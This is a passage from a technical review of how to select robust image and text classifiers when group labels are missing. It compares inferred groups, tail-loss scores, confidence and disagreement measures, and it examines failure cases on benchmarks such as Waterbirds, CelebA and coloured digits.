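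Adaptation did not always help. In Massachusetts, it lowered TabPFN's worst-group accuracy from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent. When Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent. Adapting with true groups avoided the Michigan loss, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups did not match the groups used for evaluation. A user without group labels could not have seen this from the clusters alone. If the candidate pool included the unadapted model, the user could keep it, but only if it ranked first on the estimated groups.

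### Concepts and named attributes

A cluster describes a whole image, but a spurious attribute is often only part of it. The concept-balancing method CoBalT therefore uses an attention module to summarise each image in four vectors, called slots, each covering a region such as a bird's body or the trees behind it. It matches each slot to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of concepts. Every combination of a class and a concept is an inferred group, so an image can belong to several groups. Arefin and colleagues used these groups in the comparison of stopping criteria described earlier.

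The size of the dictionary plays the same role as the number of clusters. On CelebA, Arefin and colleagues obtained these test accuracies:

| Concepts in the dictionary | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 74.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Average | 93.5% | 92.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% |

Choosing the dictionary by average accuracy would mean using four concepts and losing 14 points on the worst group. Inferred groups are hard to use for this choice because each dictionary defines different groups, so the scores are not comparable.

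Concept groups suit attributes that occupy their own region of the image, such as a background. Arefin and colleagues suggest that this is why CoBalT has less of an advantage on coloured digits, where the colour is part of the digit, and on CelebA, where gender is not confined to one part of the face. The groups also added little on ImageNet-9, a nine-class object dataset whose test images have altered backgrounds. Stopping by the worst inferred group gave 80.1 per cent accuracy on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, compared with 80.3 per cent when stopping by average accuracy.

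Concepts found this way have no names, so someone has to look at examples to guess what each one means. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase, the user can instead name candidate attributes in advance ("on land", "on water"). The user then labels each validation image with the phrase that fits it best and computes accuracy for each combination of class and phrase. A captioning model can suggest phrases that are common in one class and rare in another, and the user can drop those that describe a legitimate part of the task, such as webbed feet.

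Even an accurate labeller gives impure groups when the minority is small. Suppose 10,000 validation images have the Waterbirds training shares, and the vision-language model names the background correctly 95 per cent of the time. It labels 114 of the 120 waterbirds on land correctly, but also puts 110 of the 2,200 waterbirds on water in the same group. Nearly half of that group then comes from the majority, and B's lead over A shrinks from 28 points to about 12, which is still enough to pick B in a large validation set. A missing phrase is more serious, because labelling the listed attributes accurately will not reveal a failure on one that nobody listed. Arefin and colleagues make the related objection that DISC, an earlier method built on a bank of human-readable concepts, needs annotations of the potential spurious features.

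### The mean loss over the worst examples

Another way to avoid defining groups is to average a candidate's loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples where its loss is highest. This is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which CVaR DRO minimises in training. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deleting low-loss examples and averaging the rest. CVaR is also the highest average loss on any subpopulation making up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, so it looks like a natural substitute for worst-group loss.

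If $L$ is the loss on a random example and $(x)_+$ means $\max(x,0)$, the dual form is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[(L-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses from the rest. With ten examples and $\alpha=0.2$, $\eta$ lies between the second- and third-largest losses, $l_2$ and $l_3$, and the expression becomes $\eta+\tfrac12\big[(l_1-\eta)+(l_2-\eta)\big]$. The $\eta$ terms cancel, leaving the mean of the two largest losses.

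For accuracy, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let $e$ be the candidate's overall error rate. For $\eta$ between 0 and 1, only mistakes exceed the cut-off, each by $1-\eta$, so the expression is

$$\eta+\frac{e(1-\eta)}{\alpha}=\frac{e}{\alpha}+\eta\left(1-\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

This is a straight line in $\eta$. If $e<\alpha$ it is lowest at $\eta=0$, where it equals $e/\alpha$. If $e>\alpha$ it is lowest at $\eta=1$, where it equals 1. Values of $\eta$ outside this range never give a lower result, so

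$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

The score depends only on the overall error rate and never falls as that rate rises, so it can tie two candidates but never reverse their ranking by average accuracy. This is because each candidate is judged on its own mistakes, regardless of which examples it gets wrong. A minority group matters only because it is the same set of examples for every candidate.

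Cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives the correct class less probability, can reverse the ranking, though not necessarily for a good reason. Suppose A makes mistakes on 2.2 per cent of examples and B on 5.3 per cent, as in the earlier Waterbirds example, and $\alpha$ is 5.3 per cent. A gives the correct class a probability of 98 per cent when its prediction is right and 2 per cent when it is wrong. B gives the correct class 30 per cent when its prediction is wrong. The tail loss is then 1.64 for A and 1.20 for B, so the user selects B. Dividing A's outputs by three before converting them to probabilities changes none of its predictions, but it lowers A's tail loss to 0.78, so the user selects A. Users who rely on this score should at least calibrate every candidate in the same way first.

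Training results also suggest that loss tails are a weak substitute for groups. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed text features from CivilComments. Minimising CVaR gave a worst-group accuracy of 23.0 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for ERM and 45.6 per cent for GroupDRO with group labels. The high-loss examples evidently included some from the minority groups, but the experiment used CVaR as a training objective and did not directly measure how well it ranks trained models.

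### Averaging over attributes first

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids the problem by averaging losses before taking the tail. The user chooses attributes $Z$, such as age, race or text length. The method estimates the mean loss at each value of $Z$, $\mu(Z)=\mathbb E[L\mid Z]$, and then computes $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z))$. The tail is therefore made up of kinds of example on which the model often fails, rather than individual mistakes.

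The table shows both versions applied to A and B with Waterbirds training shares, taking $Z$ to be the class and the background. Entries are error rates, so lower is better.

| $\alpha$ | A, individual mistakes | B, individual mistakes | A, averaged within $Z$ | B, averaged within $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 40.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 43.8% | 100% | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 11.0% | 26.4% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
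| 100% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

Averaging within $Z$ selects B whenever $\alpha$ is below about 23 per cent. When $\alpha$ is 1.2 per cent, the share of waterbirds on land, the score equals the worst-group error.

A user who can put the background into $Z$ already has group labels. The method is more useful when $Z$ contains many recorded attributes and nobody knows which combination matters, but the score then depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ is only the class and $\alpha$ is no larger than the weakest class's share, the score reduces to worst-class error. If $Z$ identifies every example, $\mu(Z)$ is that example's loss and the score is again $\min(1,e/\alpha)$. A useful $Z$ predicts membership of the minority group but still leaves enough examples to average over.

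With many attributes, most combinations are too rare for a simple average, so the method uses regression.

1. Split the validation data into folds and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, train a regression model to predict the candidate's loss from $Z$.
3. In the fold set aside, compute the tail mean of the predicted losses.
4. Correct it by adding the mean difference between actual and predicted loss among examples in the predicted tail.
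5. Repeat for every fold and average the results.

Steps 3 and 4 together amount to averaging the actual losses of the examples that the regression ranks worst. If the regression is poor, those examples are not really the worst, and apart from sampling error the result is too low. A candidate can therefore look robust simply because its failures are hard to predict from $Z$.

Li, Namkoong and Xia prove that the estimate converges at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate even if the regression converges more slowly, as long as the regression's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$. They assume that the validation examples are independent of the training data and that $\mu(Z)$ varies smoothly around the cut-off. The smoothness assumption fails in the Waterbirds example, where $\mu(Z)$ takes only four values. Their finite-sample bounds do not need smoothness, but they grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so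 a group with a 1 per cent share requires far more data than one with 20 per cent.

The user still has to set $\alpha$. One option is the share of the smallest known group that matters. For a dataset on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia use the least common race among patients aged 50 or over, which gives 5 per cent. The other option is to fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model meets it. If the limit is a 15 per cent error rate, model A meets it only for subpopulations that make up at least 8.5 per cent of the data, while B meets it for subpopulations of any size.

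### Label noise and hard examples

Wrong labels and intrinsically difficult examples can both produce a high loss without any spurious attribute. Their effect depends on how they are spread through the data. With two classes, if a fraction $\nu$ of labels is wrong at random everywhere in $Z$, a true error rate $e$ appears as

$$e(1-\nu)+(1-e)\nu=\nu+(1-2\nu)e.$$

For $\nu$ below one half, this keeps candidates in the same order within every group. With 5 per cent noise, A's and B's error rates on waterbirds on land would appear as 41.0 and 15.8 per cent instead of 40 and 12. Noise can change the order when candidates are scored by the tail of individual cross-entropy losses, because a model that confidently predicts the true class incurs a very large loss wherever the label is wrong.

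Even at a low noise rate, mislabelled examples can match or outnumber a small group if the classes differ in size. If 1 per cent of the non-blond faces in CelebA's training set were mislabelled "blond", the blond class would gain 1,385 false examples, almost as many as its 1,387 blond men. A clustering method could easily mistake these examples for a minority group.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE with deliberately corrupted labels. Its worst-group accuracy on the digits was still about 3 points higher than ERM's, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than the smallest true group had examples. This required discarding small clusters, which would also discard a small minority group. They left Waterbirds out of the test because its smallest group is 1 per cent of the data.

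Hard examples pose a different problem, since every candidate may do poorly on them. Sohoni and colleagues found such a group in skin-lesion photographs. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 60 per cent of runs, GEORGE also split the images without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77 per cent of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7 per cent in the other. The dataset's patch labels alone would not have revealed this group.

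It was a real weakness, but a poor basis for choosing a model. The AUROC for telling benign lesions that needed a biopsy from malignant ones was 0.872 for ERM, 0.881 for GEORGE and 0.876 for GroupDRO trained on the patch labels. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in each figure. If a cluster like this has the lowest accuracy for every candidate, it alone determines the selection, even when the candidates differ more on other clusters. Users can spot this by listing every candidate's accuracy on every cluster. A cluster where all candidates do equally badly is a reason for caution about deployment, but the choice should rest on the clusters where they differ.

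### Confidence, disagreement and consistency

Unlabelled data are often plentiful, and several scores use them to estimate accuracy. Confidence and disagreement scores are designed to estimate average accuracy, usually on data from a new source. A score can do this well and still be uninformative about worst-group accuracy.

**Confidence** scores use the probability a model gives to its predicted class. The simplest is the mean of these probabilities. Another sets a threshold so that the share of labelled validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy, then reports the share of unlabelled examples above it. If the unlabelled data come from the same distribution as the validation data, both scores can at best reproduce average accuracy, and so select A over B.

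A model can also be perfectly calibrated and have zero accuracy on a minority group. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4 per cent of the birds on land are landbirds and 85.2 per cent of those on water are waterbirds. A classifier that used only the background and gave these percentages as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with mean confidence and average accuracy both at 95 per cent. But it would misclassify every waterbird on land with 98.4 per cent confidence.

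**Disagreement** is the share of unlabelled examples on which two models predict different classes. With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a fraction $e_{12}$ of examples, then

$$\text{disagreement}=e_1+e_2-2e_{12}.$$

Low disagreement therefore means either that both models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Spurious attributes make shared mistakes more likely. Two classifiers that use only the background each have a 5 per cent error rate on data with the same group proportions as the training set, but they never disagree. Two models with B's accuracies and independent mistakes within each group would disagree on about 10 per cent of images. A user who treated disagreement as a sign of error would choose the background classifiers, which get every minority example wrong.

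**Consistency** is the share of predictions that stay the same when the input changes. What it measures depends on the change. Flipping or slightly cropping a photograph leaves the background in place, so a classifier that relies on the background can easily score well. Replacing a water background with land tests directly for reliance on the spurious attribute, but the user has to know the attribute and be able to edit it. GRIT's training pairs, which show the same car against different backgrounds, would suit such a test.

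A model that always predicts the same class is perfectly consistent, so the score needs to be combined with accuracy. Suppose a candidate classifies a fraction $a$ of waterbirds on water correctly, and a fraction $\kappa$ of its predictions on those images stay the same when the background is changed to land. The candidate then classifies at least a fraction $a+\kappa-1$ of the edited images correctly. With $a=0.95$ and $\kappa=0.93$, its accuracy on the edited images is at least 88 per cent. Unlike confidence or disagreement, this combination gives a lower bound on accuracy for a specific minority group, without any real examples from it. How well the bound holds for real photographs depends on how closely the edited images resemble them.

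## When inferred groups favour the wrong model

A score based on a reference model's mistakes is higher for candidates that do well where the feature behind those mistakes is misleading. This works if that feature is spurious. If the task is really about that feature, the worse candidate scores higher, and nothing in the validation data reveals the error.

### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a small example. Each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the label is 0 or 1. The shape of the digit matches the label in 75 per cent of images, and the colour matches it in 85 per cent. The images come from two sources in equal numbers, but nobody has recorded which image came from which source. Two different processes could have produced them:

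- **Shape is reliable.** It matches the label in 75 per cent of images in both sources. Colour matches in 80 per cent of images from one source and 90 per cent from the other.
- **Colour is reliable.** It matches in 85 per cent of images in both sources. Shape matches in 80 per cent of images from one source and 70 per cent from the other.

Either way, both features match the label in 63.75 per cent of the pooled images, only colour matches in 21.25 per cent, only shape in 11.25 per cent, and neither in 3.75 per cent. Now take one candidate that follows shape and one that follows colour, and define the groups by the label and the spurious feature:

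| Candidate | Worst-group accuracy if shape is reliable | Worst-group accuracy if colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 75% | 0% |
| Follows colour | 0% | 85% |

Any score computed from the pooled images and their labels has the same value in both cases, so it selects the same candidate in both, and more validation images would not change this. Average accuracy selects the candidate that follows colour. Groups inferred from a reference model that follows colour select the candidate that follows shape. That candidate gets 75 per cent in every cell, while the one that follows colour gets nothing right in the cells where colour predicts the wrong label. Each rule has zero regret in one case and a regret of 75 or 85 points in the other.

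Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Whenever pooled data contain a spurious feature, a different process with different reliable features could have produced the same data. They also trained classifiers on both versions of the digits and tested them where the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time:

| Method | Knows the source of each image | Test accuracy, shape reliable | Test accuracy, colour reliable |
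|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Without the sources, each method in effect trains one classifier for both columns. For example, a classifier that predicts from shape on 89 per cent of the images where the two features conflict would score about 68 and 18 per cent, close to EIIL's results.

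Knowing the sources helps because the reliable feature is equally accurate in both. Scoring candidates by their lowest accuracy over the sources would still work badly, because when shape is reliable, the candidate that follows colour is more accurate in both sources (80 and 90 per cent, against 75 and 75 for the candidate that follows shape). The change in its accuracy between sources is the evidence against it. Lin and colleagues suggest using dates, locations and other recorded details in place of source labels, and users who have such records can check how stable each candidate's accuracy is across them.

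How strongly a feature predicts the label doesn't show whether the feature is spurious, either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured the mutual information between features and labels (how much one reveals about the other). In a film-genre dataset, some mainly spurious features of appearance and setting revealed more about the genre than several features that mattered to the task.

### Four coloured-digit tasks

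Pezeshki and colleagues extended the digit experiment to four tasks by also making shape the stronger predictor. They compared ERM with XRM followed by GroupDRO. The first two rows of this table have identical pooled training data, as do the last two.

| Reliable feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | ERM, test accuracy | XRM and GroupDRO, test accuracy | Reliable feature alone |
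|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM wins by 34 and 15 points in the two cases where shape is the reliable feature, and loses by 28 and 35 points in the two where colour is. The winner is the same whichever feature predicts the label better. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and XRM treats easily learned features as spurious.

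The exact figures are less trustworthy than the pattern. Identical training data should produce the same classifiers on average, and a classifier with 71 per cent accuracy on the first test could reach at most 37 per cent on the second, but the reported figure is 57. Something other than the training data, perhaps the tuning, must have differed between the runs.

Pezeshki and colleagues also state that good inferred groups must give no further information about the label once the reliable feature is known. Suppose the reference model follows colour. If shape is reliable, then 75 per cent of the images with a given shape have the matching label, whether or not colour misled the model. If colour is reliable, the condition fails completely, because every red image that the model got right has one label and every red image that it got wrong has the other. Only users who know which feature ought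 to matter can run this check, by measuring how well that feature predicts the label in each inferred group.

Ghaznavi and colleagues reply that their method, EVaLS, is consistent with the impossibility result because it only reduces a particular trained network's reliance on the shortcuts it has learned, and does not try to identify spurious features in general. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the user to decide whether that reliance is a fault. The answer is obvious when a network classifies birds by their backgrounds, but for coloured digits it depends on facts that are not in the data.

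### Spurious attributes that networks learn slowly

Even when the attribute is spurious, inferring groups from it requires a reference model that learns the attribute long before the features of the class. Joshi and colleagues tested this with SpuCoSun, a dataset of four kinds of scene. They used an image generator to add an object to each scene, and in 98.5 per cent of each class's images the object is of the type assigned to that class. Recreational scenes, for example, are assigned sports equipment. This is always a golf ball in the fast version of the dataset, but may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball in the slow version, which takes a network longer to learn. The images are otherwise the same.

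| Method | True group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, fast version | Worst-group accuracy, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 21.9 ± 3.5% | 29.3 ± 1.4% |
| JTT | no | 63.5 ± 0.3% | 55.8 ± 1.1% |
| SPARE | no | 66.3 ± 1.6% | 62.2 ± 1.4% |
| EIIL | no | 64.4 ± 3.2% | 65.9 ± 1.3% |
| Equal sampling of groups | yes | 64.4 ± 1.5% | 69.9 ± 0.6% |

The slow version is easier for ERM and for training with true groups, but harder for JTT and for SPARE, which separates groups by a network's outputs early in training. In the slow version, the early network already relies partly on the scene itself, so it classifies more minority images correctly, and JTT and SPARE treat those images as majority images. EIIL's results hardly differ between the versions.

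Because Joshi and colleagues selected every model with true group labels, the table shows damage to training only. The damage to a selection score can be calculated. Let $k$ be the share of majority examples that the reference model gets wrong, $m$ the share of minority examples that it gets wrong, and $\rho$ the majority's share of the class. The majority's share of the cell of mistakes is then

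$$c=\frac{k\rho}{k\rho+m(1-\rho)}.$$

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) prove the special case $m=1-k$ in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. With $\rho=0.95$ and $k=0.02$, 72 per cent of the mistakes are minority examples. The next table applies the formula to models A and B. B's measured lead on waterbirds was $28-32c$ points.

| Mistakes on majority, $k$ | Mistakes on minority, $m$ | Majority share of the cell, $c$ | B's lead (points) |
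|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 0.28 | 19.1 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.54 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.79 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.90 | −1.0 |

In the last row, the reference model's error rate is still twice as high on minority examples as on majority examples, but A gets the better score.

One sign of a slow attribute is that the reference model's mistakes keep changing from epoch to epoch. With a fast attribute, there should be a stretch of training in which the model has learned the attribute and little else, so its mistakes stay much the same. If no such stretch exists, the inferred groups depend heavily on when training stops. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* looks for minority examples at the end of training, which avoids having to choose an epoch. Its method reaches 80.8 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 85.8 per cent for the same rebalancing with true group labels.

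### Attributes that leave no trace in the predictions

Some groups are rare or difficult without involving a strong shortcut. In CivilComments, 11 per cent of non-toxic comments and 14 per cent of toxic ones mention men. Such an attribute barely helps a network predict toxicity, so the network's outputs contain little information about it and its mistakes are not concentrated in one group.

The group shift that Ghaznavi and colleagues measured between EIIL's environments averaged 28.7 percentage points across Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars (excluding CelebA's non-blond class, which has no minority group), compared with 0.8 in the toxic class of CivilComments. For a group that makes up 10 per cent of a class, a 0.8-point shift could mean 9.6 per cent in one environment and 10.4 in the other.

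XRM's results on the same dataset, CivilComments, are mixed. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned ERM models with three kinds of validation groups. The selected models' worst-group accuracy was 74.0 per cent with human-annotated groups, 67.2 with classes as the groups and 64.7 with XRM's inferred groups. ERM ignores groups in training, so the differences come from selection. When GroupDRO used the groups for both training and selection, worst-group accuracy was 72.2 per cent with XRM's groups and 66.6 with classes. XRM's groups were therefore useful for training, even though they were poor for selecting ERM models.

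EIIL always returns two environments, so its output doesn't show when it has failed to find a real split. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes a method that makes this failure easier to see. It assigns each example to the nearest class centre in a network's features and treats examples nearest to another class's centre as the minority. If the spurious feature is too weak, one side of the split can be empty, and the method leaves that class out. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that SpRAy, which finds groups by clustering maps of the pixels behind each prediction, may instead pick up chance features when groups differ greatly in size.

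A shuffling test can reveal when inferred groups add little to the class labels. Within each class, the user randomly reassigns examples among the inferred groups, keeping the group sizes the same, and selects a model again. If most shuffles lead to the same model as the original groups did, the groups have added little. If most lead to a different model, this shows only that the groups are not random, since they could differ merely in how many blurred or mislabelled images they contain.

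### Groups missing from the validation set

A score cannot measure accuracy on a group that has no validation examples, even with true group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues built the sMPI3D dataset to study this problem. Its photographs show a robotic arm holding an object with one of six shapes and one of six colours, and the task is to name the shape. In the training and validation images, each shape appears in only two to five of the colours. The test images include all 36 combinations equally.

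| Colours seen per shape | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images with a combination seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM, test accuracy | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| GroupDRO with true colour labels | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

The first three methods score about the same as a classifier that gets every familiar combination right and every new one wrong. uLA does much better. With three colours per shape, its score implies about 61 per cent accuracy on the new combinations, assuming it made no mistakes on the familiar ones.

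Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-supervised pretraining, and they say inferring the colour remains an open problem in this setting. The improvement is not evidence for uLA's selection score, because that score was computed without the new combinations. If two candidates are both perfect on the familiar combinations, every validation score rates them equally, even if one fails on all the new ones.

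A validation set can also miss a group by chance. In UrbanCars, for example, a random validation sample of 1,000 images with the same group proportions as the training set would have about a 29 per cent chance of containing no urban cars with both attributes mismatched.

If the attributes have names, missing combinations appear as zeros in a table of class against attribute. Inferred groups are less informative, because an empty cell in uLA's grid may mean that a combination is missing, or only that the linear probe never confuses those two classes. If software skips empty cells when averaging, the score doesn't show that there were any, so it helps to print the cell counts next to it.

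### Several shortcuts at once

Group labels for one spurious attribute can make a model look robust when it relies on another spurious attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues built Dominoes-CMF, the dataset of vehicles and animals described earlier, to test this. The second picture in each image shows either a digit or clothing, and this known attribute matches the class 75 per cent of the time. That picture is also either red or green, an unknown attribute that matches the class 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time.

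In the 95 per cent version, ERM classified 98.1 per cent of vehicles with red clothing correctly but only 36.8 per cent of those with green clothing. Grouping by class and type puts these images together. If the validation data have the training shares, accuracy on vehicles with clothing is

$$0.95\times98.1+0.05\times36.8\approx95.0\text{ per cent}.$$

Accuracy on the other three known groups is also about 95 per cent or higher. Someone with perfect labels for type would therefore measure a worst-group accuracy of about 95 per cent for a model whose true worst-group accuracy is 37 per cent.

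The next table gives worst-group test accuracy when both attributes are considered. Like Deep Feature Reweighting, EVaLS refits only the last layer, but it uses the examples with the highest and lowest losses instead of balanced groups.

| Method | Use of the type labels | Colour matches 85% | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 68.3 ± 1.5% | 50.6 ± 1.0% | 36.8 ± 2.0% |
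| Deep Feature Reweighting | training and selection | 70.7 ± 0.5% | 60.2 ± 1.2% | 42.7 ± 2.7% |
| EVaLS with known groups | selection only | 70.1 ± 2.9% | 63.6 ± 1.3% | 48.5 ± 0.8% |
| EVaLS with inferred groups | none | 73.0 ± 4.8% | 67.1 ± 4.2% | 51.2 ± 1.4% |

At 95 per cent, EVaLS with inferred groups beats Deep Feature Reweighting by 8.4 points. Changing the selector accounts for only 2.6 of those points, and training without the type labels accounts for the rest. The robustness also comes with a drop in average accuracy over the groups, from 95.4 per cent with ERM to 77.5 per cent.

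Inferred groups can cover two shortcuts here because the ERM network relies on both. If the reference model relied only on colour, its groups would ignore type, and the score would miss reliance on type instead. Coverage can also be partial. In UrbanCars, the group shift ranged from 13.8 to 62.1 points across the six minority groups, so EIIL's environments separated some of them far better than others.

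Users who have labels for one attribute can score each candidate on both the known and the inferred groups. A candidate that ranks high on the known groups but low on the inferred ones may rely on a second shortcut. Users can look for that shortcut in the images the candidate misclassifies in its weakest inferred group.

### Training and selecting on the same inferred groups

Several methods use the same guesses about group membership for both training and model selection. XRM's groups usually serve both to train GroupDRO models and to choose among them. uLA uses one linear probe to adjust training and to define the selection score. EVaLS uses separate halves of the validation data for refitting and selection, but the same ERM network guides both. Separate halves prevent a candidate from scoring well by memorising validation examples, but they do not help if the guesses are wrong in the same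 way in both halves.

The coloured digits show the worst case. Suppose colour is reliable and the reference model predicts from it. GroupDRO trained on the inferred groups learns to predict from shape and scores 75 per cent in every inferred validation group, while a candidate that predicts from colour scores zero in two of them. Validation therefore favours the shape model, and would still do so with new random seeds and a larger validation set. But the shape model's true worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the colour model.

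When errors in the inferred groups are less extreme, the score may still favour candidates trained on those groups. The GEORGE results of Sohoni and colleagues give a rough measure of this. On Waterbirds, worst-cluster accuracy overstated true worst-group accuracy by 3.8 points more for the model trained on the clusters than for ERM. The difference was 1.4 points on CelebA and −0.6 on the digits. An advantage of this size would change which model is selected only when the candidates' true accuracies are close.

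Garg and colleagues go further and let each candidate model define its own groups. Their neural classification tree splits each class into an easy branch, for examples the network gets right, and a hard branch for the rest, then trains a separate output for each branch. To choose hyperparameters and tree depth, they group validation examples by the branch the model assigns them to and score each candidate by its lowest branch accuracy.

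Each branch represents one class, so its accuracy is a precision, the share of examples in the branch that belong to that class. Suppose a model puts all 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set into a "not blond" branch with 12,000 faces that belong there. The branch would still be 98.5 per cent accurate, although the model got every blond man wrong. Garg and colleagues report that the score tracked true worst-group accuracy closely on their five benchmarks, and their models reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.1 on CelebA. They also warn that the score can fall faster than the true accuracy and stop the tree's growth too early. It is safer to define the groups before comparing candidates, using the true class labels and one reference model.

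None of these experiments isolates the effect of using the same groups for both training and selection. That would require comparing two selectors on the same pool of candidates, with only one selector using the training groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues come closest by applying EIIL's groups to candidates from three methods that refit the last layer. One of these methods, Automatic Feature Reweighting, gives more weight to examples for which the ERM network assigned a low probability to the correct class.

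| Method | Basis for choosing or weighting the training examples | Waterbirds, true groups | Waterbirds, EIIL groups | CelebA, true groups | CelebA, EIIL groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | true groups | 92.9% | 92.2% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | ERM network's probabilities | 90.4% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| EVaLS | ERM network's losses | 89.4% | 88.4% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

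The column headings give the groups used for selection. Automatic Feature Reweighting loses 8 to 10 points with inferred groups, while EVaLS loses almost nothing. Both use the same ERM network in training and selection, so sharing a network does not by itself predict a large loss. The true-group figures for the first two methods come from other experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

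To check whether the inferred groups favour models trained on them, a user can add candidates trained without them, such as ERM and class-balanced models, and score the whole pool with a second set of groups from a different kind of reference model. If a candidate leads only on the groups it was trained on, its lead is suspect. Agreement between the two sets is less informative, because an early-stopped network and a linear probe both tend to find whatever is easiest to learn. On digits whose colour reliably predicts the label, both sets would favour the same wrong candidate. To catch that error, someone has to look at the images in the cells where the candidates differ most, work out which feature distinguishes those images, and decide whether the classifier should use it.

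## How often each proxy picks a robust model

If the reference model has learned a spurious feature, a proxy based on its mistakes should favor robust models. Few published experiments show how often the proxy actually picks one, because most change the training method and the selection score at the same time.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test changes the selection score and nothing else.

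1. Train one pool of candidates and save every candidate's predictions on the validation and test sets. The pool should contain ordinary ERM models as well as robust ones, from more than one method.
2. Give the validation data the same group shares as the training data, then hide the group labels.
3. Compute every proxy on the same validation examples and record which candidate each one ranks first.
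4. Use the group labels to measure the chosen candidates' worst-group accuracy on the test set. Do the same for oracle selection and for a random choice.
5. Repeat with newly trained pools.

The success rate of a random choice shows how easy it is to pick a robust model from the pool. Repetition matters because many experiments in this field use only three runs, and a proxy that fails 30 per cent of the time still has a 34 per cent chance of succeeding in all three.

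*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) uses a similar design outside group robustness, comparing several selectors with ordinary validation and an oracle on the same pools of models. In one set of 30 comparisons, the oracle always chose a better model than ordinary validation did. Adding the proposed signal to the validation score improved the choice in 5 comparisons and worsened it in 20.

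*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) withholds the group labels until a final blind test. Its group-free rule and a comparator that uses group labels choose from the same set of coefficients. The group-free rule combines validation loss with an information criterion, but in all five runs it chose the same coefficient that validation loss alone would have chosen. Compared with matched control models, the selected models gained 2.1 points of average accuracy and lost 12.6 points of worst-group accuracy (interval 3.7 to 21.6). Anyone can check for this redundancy without group labels by counting how often a new score changes the choice.

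### Headline results that change two things

In the main results for XRM, the method based on twin networks, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 61.6 per cent over seven datasets with classes as its groups and 78.1 per cent with XRM's inferred groups. As is usual in such comparisons, the 16.5-point gain combines better training with any improvement in selection. For ERM, switching from classes to inferred groups changes only the selection, and it raised the average by 1.8 points.

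On the same average, GroupDRO scores 78.1 per cent with XRM's groups and 70.1 with human annotations. All of that lead comes from ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, where the scores were 69.7 and 10.1 per cent. Its images come from two sources, and colour usually matches the class in both. The human labels record only which source an image came from, so they don't identify the individual images that break the pattern. On the other six datasets, GroupDRO averages 79.5 per cent with XRM's groups and 80.1 with human ones.

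Methods are also hard to compare because authors often copy baselines from papers that used different search procedures. Pezeshki and colleagues list JTT twice, with an average of 76.2 per cent when validation group labels are available and 58.9 when they are not. These figures come from different experiments, so the 17-point drop does not isolate the effect of the labels. They also call JTT the second-best method without any group labels, although their table lists BAM at 79.8 per cent, just behind XRM's 80.4. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also mixes baselines from SubpopBench with figures from the original papers, but it marks which are which.

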